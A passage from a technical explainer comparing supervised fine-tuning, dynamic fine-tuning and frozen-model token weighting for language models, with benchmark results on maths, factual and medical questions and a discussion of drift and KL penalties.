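Tests that allow several attempts per problem support this explanation. Hu, Zhou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model on 10,000 written solutions and had it attempt each problem eight times. The table shows averages over five benchmarks, in percent.

| Training | Correct attempts | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 33.7 | 61.1 |
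| SFT | 33.9 | 57.5 |
| DFT | 35.9 | 49.8 |
| Weights from the frozen starting model | 38.7 | 59.8 |
| Weights from a frozen copy given the answer | 42.7 | 64.7 |

DFT slightly improved the average attempt, but the trained model solved fewer distinct problems. A developer who planned to generate many solutions and select the best would have done better with the starting model.

DFT also does badly when the data contain facts the model does not know, because it gives unfamiliar tokens little weight. On a set of factual questions, Wu and colleagues found that SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern with 10,000 medical questions, where the starting model averaged 31.4%, SFT 33.4% and DFT 29.2%.

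Zhu and colleagues attribute the failure to drift. The model concentrates on a shrinking part of the data, which lowers the effective sample size, and nothing keeps it close to the starting model. When they added a small KL penalty toward the starting model, the medical average rose to 42.0%. On maths, where drift did less harm, the penalty raised DFT's average from 27.8% to 28.8%. They also proved that DFT has a tighter bound than SFT, but the proof applies to weights for whole responses, and such weights do not explain DFT's success. When Wu and colleagues weighted whole responses by their probability, accuracy stayed at the starting model's level. The probability of a long response is too small to be a useful weight. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 200-token response has a probability of less than one in a billion.

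Fixed weights avoid the drift in another way. If a frozen model supplies the token weights, Hu, Zhou and colleagues show, the target is

$$p^*(v) \;\propto\; p_{\mathrm{data}}(v)\, p_{\mathrm{frozen}}(v)$$

and it stays the same throughout training. This has the same form as the RWR target, with the frozen model's probability in place of $\exp(r/\beta)$. A token needs support from both the data and the frozen model, so a stronger writer's solutions teach the model mainly in places where it already finds them plausible. Freezing matters in practice too. With a smaller 1.5-billion-parameter model, weights from a frozen copy that knew the answer led to an average of 32.9%, while weights from a copy that changed during training led to 29.8%.

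The contribution of the answer itself is less certain. It helped considerably in the table above, but on Qwen3-8B, weights from the frozen model gave an average of 48.6% without the answer and 47.8% with it. SFT had lowered Qwen3-8B's average from 42.7% to 36.4%. Much of the benefit of such weights may therefore come from preserving what a capable model can already do, which matters most when the model has little left to learn from the log.
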